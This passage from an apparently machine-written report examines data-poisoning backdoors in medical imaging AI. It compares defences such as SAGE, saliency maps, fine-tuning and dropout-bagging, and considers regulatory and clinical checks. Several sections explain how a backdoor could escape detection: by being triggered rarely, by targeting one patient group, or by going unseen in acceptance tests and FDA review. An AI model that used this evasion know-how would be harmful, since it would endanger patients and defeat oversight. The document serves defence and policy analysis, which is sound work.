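*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* also argues that each existing defence handles only certain attacks, or works only when the poisoning rate or trigger meets certain conditions.

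### Searching from a few confirmed examples

A maintainer who has already found some poisoned images can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, developed a way to do this with as few as 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. They first trained a separate network on other photographs to place similar images close together. SAGE then estimates the probability that a new image is poisoned as

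g = (sum of e^(τs) over the confirmed poisoned images) / (sum of e^(τs) over all verified images)

where s is the new image's similarity to a verified one, with a maximum of 1, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose τ is 13, which is close to some of the reported values. If an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones, g is 0.83 and SAGE removes the image. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is only 0.6, g is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

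Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label attacks. Against three attacks without triggers, including feature collision, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and reduced attack success to at most 5 per cent. It removed less than 2 per cent of the training set, though a third to a half of the removed images were clean.

The next table shows attack success rates (%) for four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisoned images. SPECTRE is a stronger version of spectral signatures, and FLARE checks every layer of the network for unusual features.

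| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 89 | 90 | 7 | 27 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 94 | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 94 | 76 | 7 | 34 |
| Clean accuracy | 95 | 90–95 | 90–94 | 46–55 | 93–95 |

Activation clustering had been nearly perfect on Tamang's X-rays, but it made almost no difference to the three "Wicked" attacks, in which the attacker selects the most useful images to poison. FLARE stopped all four attacks but discarded so much data that the network misclassified about half the images. SAGE offered the best compromise, but the Wicked-Blended trigger still worked on 46 per cent of images.

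SAGE's main difficulty is getting the first two poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, an expert who never missed a poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. At 0.025 per cent, the same expert would have to inspect 8,000, and one who caught only 14 per cent of poisoned images would have to inspect about 57,000. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to discovering one.

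SAGE also needs verified clean images from every class. It wrongly removed a few hundred clean images when Han and colleagues gave it two verified examples per class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random. In a medical dataset, rare diagnoses would be the most likely to be left out. The researchers have not tested SAGE on medical images and warn that it may do worse on them, because its similarity network learned from everyday photographs.

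Other defences don't need poisoned examples but require 100 to 10,000 images that are certain to be clean. According to Han and colleagues, a defence that uses 100 images performs worse than guessing if even one of them is poisoned. Sosnin and colleagues instead calculated a certified bound for retinal scans, which limits the damage without identifying any poisoned scan.

### Looking for the trigger with saliency maps

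Saliency maps exposed the black square in Nwadike and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measured how reliably seven kinds of saliency map could do this, using 21,165 chest X-rays in four classes: normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia.

The researchers planted backdoors with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. They used eight static triggers, which were grey squares or circles 20 to 60 pixels wide on images 299 pixels wide, and three dynamic triggers, which were patches of noise computed separately for each image. Every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time, while average accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.0 to 93.4 per cent.

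To test a map, the researchers replaced the area it highlighted with the same area of the original, unstamped X-ray. They counted the test as a success if the correct model's diagnosis then matched its diagnosis of the original. The table gives the percentage of successful tests for five of the seven methods.

| Method | Static square in corner, 20 pixels | Static square in corner, 60 pixels | Dynamic patch, 20 pixels | Dynamic patch, 60 pixels |
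|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 68 | 20 | 92 | 88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 57 | 18 | 93 | 82 |
| GradCAM | 56 | 13 | 27 | 10 |
| Ablation | 96 | 58 | 81 | 28 |
| LIME | 76 | 24 | 98 | 72 |

The first three methods trace the model's answer back through its parameters, while ablation and LIME alter parts of the image and measure how the answer changes. No method was best in every case. Larger triggers were harder to remove, probably because the maps tended to highlight only part of them. GradCAM's maps overlapped little with the small triggers, possibly because GradCAM works from the coarse grid of the network's last convolutional layer.

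A hospital could not repeat this test on its own patients' images. Sun and colleagues knew which images had triggers and had the clean originals to restore them. Their experiment compared explanation methods, using the triggers as the known right answer. A hospital with only clean test images would see normal maps because there would be no trigger to highlight. Even on triggered images, the maps from a model backdoored with FIBA resembled those from a clean model.

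Saliency maps might be more useful for screening training data, which already contains any poisoned images. A maintainer could search for X-rays where the model's diagnosis depends on a spot outside the lungs. Many of these would not be poisoned, such as images with a printed letter that happens to predict disease, but a developer would want to find those too.

### Repairing a model without finding the poison

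Defenders can fine-tune a model on trusted data without identifying the poisoned images or the trigger. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) took sets of photographs, replaced a tenth of the target class with falsely labelled images from other classes, and trained networks on the poisoned sets. They then continued training on smaller clean sets of about 640 flower images or 7,600 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two of their four triggers, a black square and faint stripes across the whole image.

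| Photographs | Network | Square, before | Square, after | Stripes, before | Stripes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75 | 8 | 24 | 6 |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74 | 9 | 63 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 5 | 79 | 8 |

A few epochs of fine-tuning were enough, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Most of the attack's remaining "successes" may be ordinary errors, though NasNet's 18 per cent on flowers looks too high for that. Fine-tuning was also less reliable against strong patterns that covered the whole image, but a reviewer could see those.

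Matsuo and Takemoto got a much worse result on chest X-rays, where at least 40 to 71 per cent of attacks still worked after 20 epochs of clean training. Their networks may have learned the backdoors more deeply, because training included 34,900 exposures to stamped X-rays. Truong and colleagues used at most a few hundred poisoned images and trained their ResNet-50 for about 15 epochs on average, or fewer than 5,000 exposures. The two studies also used different networks and images, so the number of exposures may not explain the difference. A developer can't know beforehand how well clean training will remove a backdoor, and without the trigger can't measure whether it has worked. The prompt repair that Khan and colleagues tested on foundation models had similarly uneven results.

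Dropout-bagging, a defence for COVID-19 X-ray models, is designed to prevent the backdoor from working. The developer divides the image into regions and trains several copies of the network, each with a different region blanked out. If the trigger is a small mark in one corner, the copy with that corner blanked out never receives it. The other copies do, and they would win an ordinary vote, so if all but one copy agree, the defence uses the dissenting copy's answer. Otherwise, the majority decides.

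The rule can turn an ordinary mistake into the final answer. Suppose four copies each choose between two diagnoses and are wrong on 5 per cent of clean images, independently of one another. On about 17 per cent of clean images, exactly one copy will be wrong, and the rule will select its answer. Real copies tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the problem. The defence also assumes that the trigger fits inside one region, so several marks in different places, or shading across the whole image, would get past it. The developer must control training from the start and pay to train every extra copy.

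### What each defence requires

| Defence | Training data | Access to the model | Trusted images | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Features | None | Poisoned images form a distinct minority of their class |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Features | None | Same, and the smaller group is small enough to flag |
| SAGE | Yes | None | About 20 clean and 2 poisoned | Other poisoned images resemble the confirmed ones |
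| Saliency maps | No | Parameters or answers, depending on the method | None | Someone has an image with the trigger |
| Fine-tuning | No | Parameters | Hundreds to thousands of clean ones | The backdoor is weak enough to fade |
| Dropout-bagging | Yes | Full control of training | None | The trigger fits inside one region |
| Comparing models | No | Answers | None | The other model lacks the same backdoor |

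A hospital that can only send images to a purchased model and receive diagnoses can check it only by comparing models or using saliency methods that don't require the model's parameters. It could ask the vendor for the results of other checks, which Tamang's software reports using the terms of NIST's risk framework. But the clustering detector flagged no images in Tamang's most heavily poisoned CIFAR-10 data, so a vendor that ran only that check would have truthfully reported finding nothing suspicious.

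### Records of where each image came from

Provenance records list who contributed each image, who labelled it and when, preferably with a hash of each file, but they don't show whether the label is correct. If a dishonest hospital submits a false diagnosis, the record will correctly name that hospital and nothing will look wrong.

Records of who contributed each image make weak detectors more useful. Suppose 50 hospitals contribute 20,000 images each, and one hospital's images include 250 poisoned ones. A detector catches all 250 but also flags 3 per cent of clean images, as in one of Tamang's runs on unpoisoned data. It flags about 30,000 images, fewer than 1 per cent of them poisoned, and a reviewer would have little hope of spotting the attack among them. When the flagged images are sorted by contributor, honest hospitals have about 600 each and the dishonest one has about 840. Chance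 alone would rarely move a hospital's total by more than 50. An unusual scanner could also produce a high total, so the maintainer would still have to investigate.

Records also limit the damage from an attack once someone discovers it. The maintainer can remove one hospital's files, or 2 per cent of the data in this example, and tell developers which models to retrain. Without records, the maintainer must either rely on an imperfect detector or abandon the dataset. Undocumented copies on sites such as Kaggle lack these records, and fake accounts make the records less useful because the named contributor may not exist.

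### Comparing the answers of different models

Abtahi and colleagues propose watching for patient groups in which a model disagrees with a competing or older model. This is the only approach in the table that a hospital could use without the vendor's help or an image containing the trigger, but it has not been validated in clinics.

Comparing two models' answers might reveal an attack only slowly, as an invented example shows. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of X-rays, independently of the other, so they disagree on 18 per cent. An attacker then raises the first model's miss rate from 10 to 55 per cent for pneumonia patients in one demographic group, where 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia. The models now disagree on 54 per cent of the group's pneumonia patients, but on only 19.8 per cent of the group as a whole. A hospital would need about 1,800 patients from the group before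 that rise exceeded twice the usual chance variation. If it monitored 20 groups, about one would cross that threshold by chance. Counting only cases where the first model answers "healthy" and the second "pneumonia" would make the attack easier to detect.

A trigger stamped on one patient's scan would not change these statistics. The two models might disagree about that patient, but they already disagree about 18 per cent of patients, so a radiologist would have to review all those cases to find the one with the trigger.

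The comparison also fails if both models learned the same backdoor. An older version doesn't help if its training data already included the poisoned images, and models from rival vendors may have trained on the same public collection. Two skin-cancer models trained on the same poisoned images from the ISIC archive could give the same wrong diagnosis.

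## Whether a poisoned model would reach patients and be noticed

A false label in a public skin-image archive harms a patient only if someone trains a model on it, a hospital adopts the model, and the label leads to a wrong diagnosis. Several groups test the model along the way, but they mostly measure how well it does on ordinary patients. Those tests work well for finding a model that is worse for everybody, but they are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

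### Public images in commercial devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic image software as a medical device. It exempts some software that advises clinicians, but Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software for analysing medical images can't qualify, even under the looser rules of January 2026. Makers of such software therefore generally have to apply to the FDA before selling it. One route is 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

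Makers can train diagnostic AI devices on public images. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that makers who use an existing database explain why it is suitable. It also recommends that they name the clinical sites, describe the annotators' expertise and plan how to handle wrong labels. Under the draft, a public summary should give the size and source of the datasets.

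These are only recommendations, and makers can leave confidential commercial information out of the summary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a device was trained on the ISIC archive or the NIH chest X-rays, which makes it hard to count how many cleared devices rely on public or crowdsourced data. A maker who starts from another company's foundation model may not know what that model was trained on either. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA raised the idea of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own model in an August 2026 discussion paper, which covers only generative AI and sets no requirements.

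### What each test would show

The table shows what each check is likely to reveal about three kinds of poisoned model. The last column assumes the trigger is a deliberate mark that ordinary images don't contain.

| Check | Worse for everybody | Fails in one patient group | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Visible if the test labels are correct | Visible if the developer splits the results by group | Invisible |
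| Test at other hospitals | Visible | Visible if the hospitals record the group | Invisible |
| Regulator's review | Visible in the maker's results | Visible if the failure is severe and the maker reports that group | Invisible |
| Hospital's acceptance test | Visible | Visible with enough confirmed cases from the group | Invisible |
| Use beside a clinician | Visible as frequent mistakes | Easy to confuse with existing inequality in care | Looks like an isolated mistake |
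| Long-term monitoring | Visible if someone checks the diagnoses | Visible if someone checks them by group | Invisible if the attacker uses it rarely |

The FDA recommends that test images generally come from different sites than the training images, and that makers keep those images from the model's developers. This makes the same false labels much less likely to appear in both sets. It can also expose a model that relies on a mark found at only one hospital, and the FDA gives the example of a ruler in melanoma photographs. But X-rays from another hospital won't contain the black square an attacker uses as a trigger, so testing on them won't activate the backdoor.

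In Nwadike and colleagues' formulation, the developer accepts a model if its score on an independent test set is at least some minimum, a*. When the trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel square, their backdoored model scored about as well on clean X-rays as the unpoisoned one, so no choice of a* would have rejected only the backdoored model.

A failure in one patient group is easier to find because the FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other things. But a group needs to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it.

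Even a small group of patients can reveal a severe failure if the hospital knows the correct diagnoses. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on 2,000 of its own X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia, 10 of them from the targeted group. A normal model misses 10 per cent of pneumonia cases. The poisoned model misses 55 per cent in the targeted group and the same share as a normal model in everyone else. Overall, it would miss 14 or 15 cases instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Within the group, it would miss 5 or 6 of the 10 cases instead of 1. A normal model would miss 5 or more of those 10 in fewer than one in 500 tests, while the poisoned model would do so in about three out of four.

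This test needs only about 200 patients from the group. In the similar example with invented figures, comparing two models' answers took about 1,800 patients because nobody knew which model was right. The hospital would still miss a mild failure, and the 250 false labels in Abtahi and colleagues' pneumonia scenario may cause only a mild one.

A hospital that trains its own model may have fewer outside checks. Abtahi and colleagues argue that in-house development is no safer, because an insider can poison the data just as easily and hospitals usually have smaller security teams than large vendors.

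### What clinicians and monitoring would catch

The harm a poisoned model does depends on how the hospital uses it. Suppose again that the model misses 55 per cent of pneumonia cases in one group. If a radiologist reads every scan without seeing the model's answer, misses 10 per cent of cases, and makes mistakes independently of the model, only 5.5 per cent of cases will get past both. If nobody reads the scans that the model labels healthy, the hospital will miss at least 55 per cent.

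A radiologist's chance of catching the model's errors also depends on the type of attack. A strong backdoor can make a model classify even obvious pneumonia as healthy, which a radiologist would probably notice. One-way label flips raise the effective cutoff for a positive result, so they mostly affect borderline cases, which a radiologist is also most likely to miss.

A single disagreement between a radiologist and the model would rarely arouse suspicion, because radiologists also disagree with each other. Abtahi and colleagues put that rate at about 3 to 5 per cent of cases, even in expert panels. The FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated, or when one professional uses the device and another treats the patient.

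Monitoring after sale is also patchy. The FDA doesn't generally require a performance monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, although it can require one for some types of device or as a condition of full approval. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but someone first has to connect the harm to the device. If a poisoned model misses a pneumonia and a doctor finds it two days later, the miss will look like an ordinary error.

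Monitoring plans are mainly designed to detect changes, such as a new mix of patients or a gradual loss of accuracy. A model poisoned during its original training has the fault from its first day in the clinic, so its performance may never change. If the hospital uses the model's early results as its baseline, that baseline will include the poisoned behaviour. Poisoning at a later retraining would produce a change, but the retrained model might receive less outside review, because the FDA doesn't require a new application for every update and lets makers get some changes approved in advance.

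An attacker can hide a backdoor from performance statistics by using it rarely. Nwadike and colleagues mixed stamped X-rays into their test set and recorded the model's highest AUROC across epochs. With one stamped image in a thousand, it was 0.852, about the same as with none. It fell to 0.847 with one in a hundred, 0.761 with one in ten, and 0.662 when half the images were stamped. A fraudster who needs only a few false diagnoses could therefore go unnoticed. Stamping every tenth scan would lower the model's measured performance considerably if someone checked its answers against the correct diagnoses.

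### Who would gain, and what they would need

Nwadike and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3 to 15 per cent of the 3.3 trillion dollars the United States spends on health care each year. They suggest that practitioners and insurers might manipulate imaging models because some payments depend on the diagnosis, and that companies might do so to get a drug or device approved. Abtahi and colleagues add insurers that want to pay fewer claims and drug companies that want doctors to prescribe their products, though they discuss an attack on medical records rather than images. The estimate shows that health care fraud is common, but it doesn't show that anyone has used poisoned models to commit it.

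Someone paid per diagnosis would want the model to find disease in healthy people, so the target class would be a disease, as in Nwadike and colleagues' experiment. An insurer trying to avoid claims would want the model to miss disease in sick people.

A backdoor would be awkward for most of these people to use, because they would have to poison the training data and then, perhaps years later, get the trigger into a particular patient's image. Abtahi and colleagues assume an insider who can't interfere with the deployed system, and so can't digitally add the trigger to new scans. A dishonest clinic owner could add it to patients' scans before submitting them, but would have had to contribute poisoned images to the right dataset long before, without knowing which model an insurer or hospital would eventually use.

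The clinic owner also has simpler options, such as submitting another patient's scan. But with a backdoor, the scan still shows the right patient, the same mark works on everyone, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model. A backdoor makes most sense for someone who handles both the training data and the scans the model later reads, such as a technician who prepares images for the archive and also X-rays new patients. A company running a drug trial might be in a similar position if it had contributed training data to the model that reads the trial's scans.

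An attack on a patient group avoids the problem because the patients' own features cause the failure. But it may need far more false labels, more than 2,000 in the earlier calculation, and the attacker cannot choose which members of the group the model misdiagnoses. Such an attack suits someone who wants to harm the group or damage a hospital's reputation, but it is of little use to a clinic trying to bill for particular patients.

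### The record of real attacks

Every poisoned medical model described so far was either poisoned by researchers themselves or exists only in a scenario. None of Abtahi and colleagues' eight scenarios comes from a documented incident. Their closest real precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's product and reached thousands of its customers. The attack shows how one supplier can expose many organisations at once, but the intruders altered software, not training data.

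Abtahi and colleagues nevertheless write that clinical AI will eventually be poisoned. Their evidence doesn't support that much confidence. They show that many people have access to training data and some have a motive, but not that those people would prefer poisoning to ordinary fraud or sabotage.

Abtahi and colleagues' analysis includes no documented case, but this is only weak reassurance because hospitals might not recognise an attack. A hospital that found its model missing pneumonia in women would have good reason to suspect unrepresentative training data first. The researchers want regulators to set up a way to report suspected manipulation of medical AI, which would at least make future records more informative.

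### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning by name and requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular poisoning test. The duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the category in which the Act originally placed medical devices.

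Abtahi and colleagues say that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. That is fair if they mean a named test with a pass mark, but they leave out the Act's duty to deal with poisoning. A maker that had done nothing about the risk would struggle to show that it had complied.

The FDA's draft also names data poisoning, and separately warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training. The minimum cybersecurity testing it sets is fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed input to see whether it crashes or misbehaves, and penetration testing, in which they try to break in. Neither is likely to find a backdoor, because an X-ray stamped with the trigger is a valid file and the attacker no longer needs to break in.

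The FDA also suggests ways to control the risk, including cleaning and authenticating data, looking for anomalies, and checking cryptographic hashes, although hashes can't show that the original label was correct. For attacks that use forged data, it also suggests differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single image. In its simplest form, a setting called ε controls the limit. Adding one image can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. For 250 images the limit is e^(250ε), which is too large to guarantee anything when ε is 1. A much smaller ε would give a useful guarantee, but the extra noise would probably make the model less accurate.

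The draft dates from January 2025. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. Like the draft, the final version would contain recommendations that aren't legally binding.

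The FDA also has general guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) says the latest version is non-binding and replaced one from June 2025. The security company Blue Goat Cyber dates the latest version to 3 February 2026 and distinguishes it from Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which imposes legal duties on makers of certain devices with software.

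FDA reviewers may ask for more than the documents suggest. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products with no internet connection and only a USB port. This is one firm's impression of its clients' applications, and reviewers can ask about poisoning without requiring a test for it. But a maker that has to answer such a question will need some account of where its images came from.

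Tamang describes guidance published in November 2025 by the cybersecurity group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American health care coalition of more than 400 organisations. The guidance identifies model poisoning and data corruption as threats that need dedicated incident response plans and devices designed with security in mind. Tamang's summary doesn't mention a compulsory poisoning test, and a coalition can't impose legal duties. Tamang also points out that a June 2026 presidential order directing agencies to help rural hospitals and others get cybersecurity tools doesn't mention data poisoning.

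### Whether privacy law prevents detection

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes poisoning harder to find. The American health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how hospitals can combine and analyse patients' records. Detecting an attack may require such analysis, but a hospital may be unable to justify the analysis without evidence of an attack. Abtahi and colleagues say that most institutions avoid searching large numbers of identifiable records for anomalies for fear of breaking the rules.

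But they list provisions that allow such work. HIPAA permits hospitals to use records for their own operations, and for research under conditions such as ethical approval, removal of identifying details, or a data-use agreement. They read the GDPR as allowing processing for legitimate security interests. They conclude that hospitals face "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", a much weaker claim than saying the law prevents detection. They caution that this is their interpretation, not legal advice.

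Their argument is strongest in the fake-patient scenario, where a hospital would have to flag individuals as suspicious because of their visits. It is weaker for diagnostic imaging. To find out whether a model misses pneumonia more often in women, a hospital needs to compare the model's answers with its own confirmed diagnoses and count the errors, which doesn't require accusing any patient or making automated decisions about their care.

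Hospitals could also combine their counts of missed cases without exchanging scans or names. Suppose 50 hospitals each have 10 pneumonia patients from one group, and poisoning has raised the miss rate from 10 to 15 per cent. A single hospital would expect 1.5 missed cases instead of 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the hospitals would expect 75 instead of 50, a rise of almost four times the usual chance variation.

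Privacy rules could still hinder an investigation. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, so a hospital may not have recorded the group it needs to check. Very small counts can identify patients, so hospitals may refuse to share them. If the counts did reveal a problem, the hardest step would be tracing the false labels to a contributor, because investigators would need the original images and records.

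The European Health Data Space, which will connect health data across the EU's 27 member states, could make both attacks and detection easier. Abtahi and colleagues worry that it will give attackers more points of entry and that privacy protections could delay discovery by 12 to 24 months. They also expect differences between countries to aid detection, because a model that failed in only one country would stand out. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules, which Abtahi and colleagues want to include adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.
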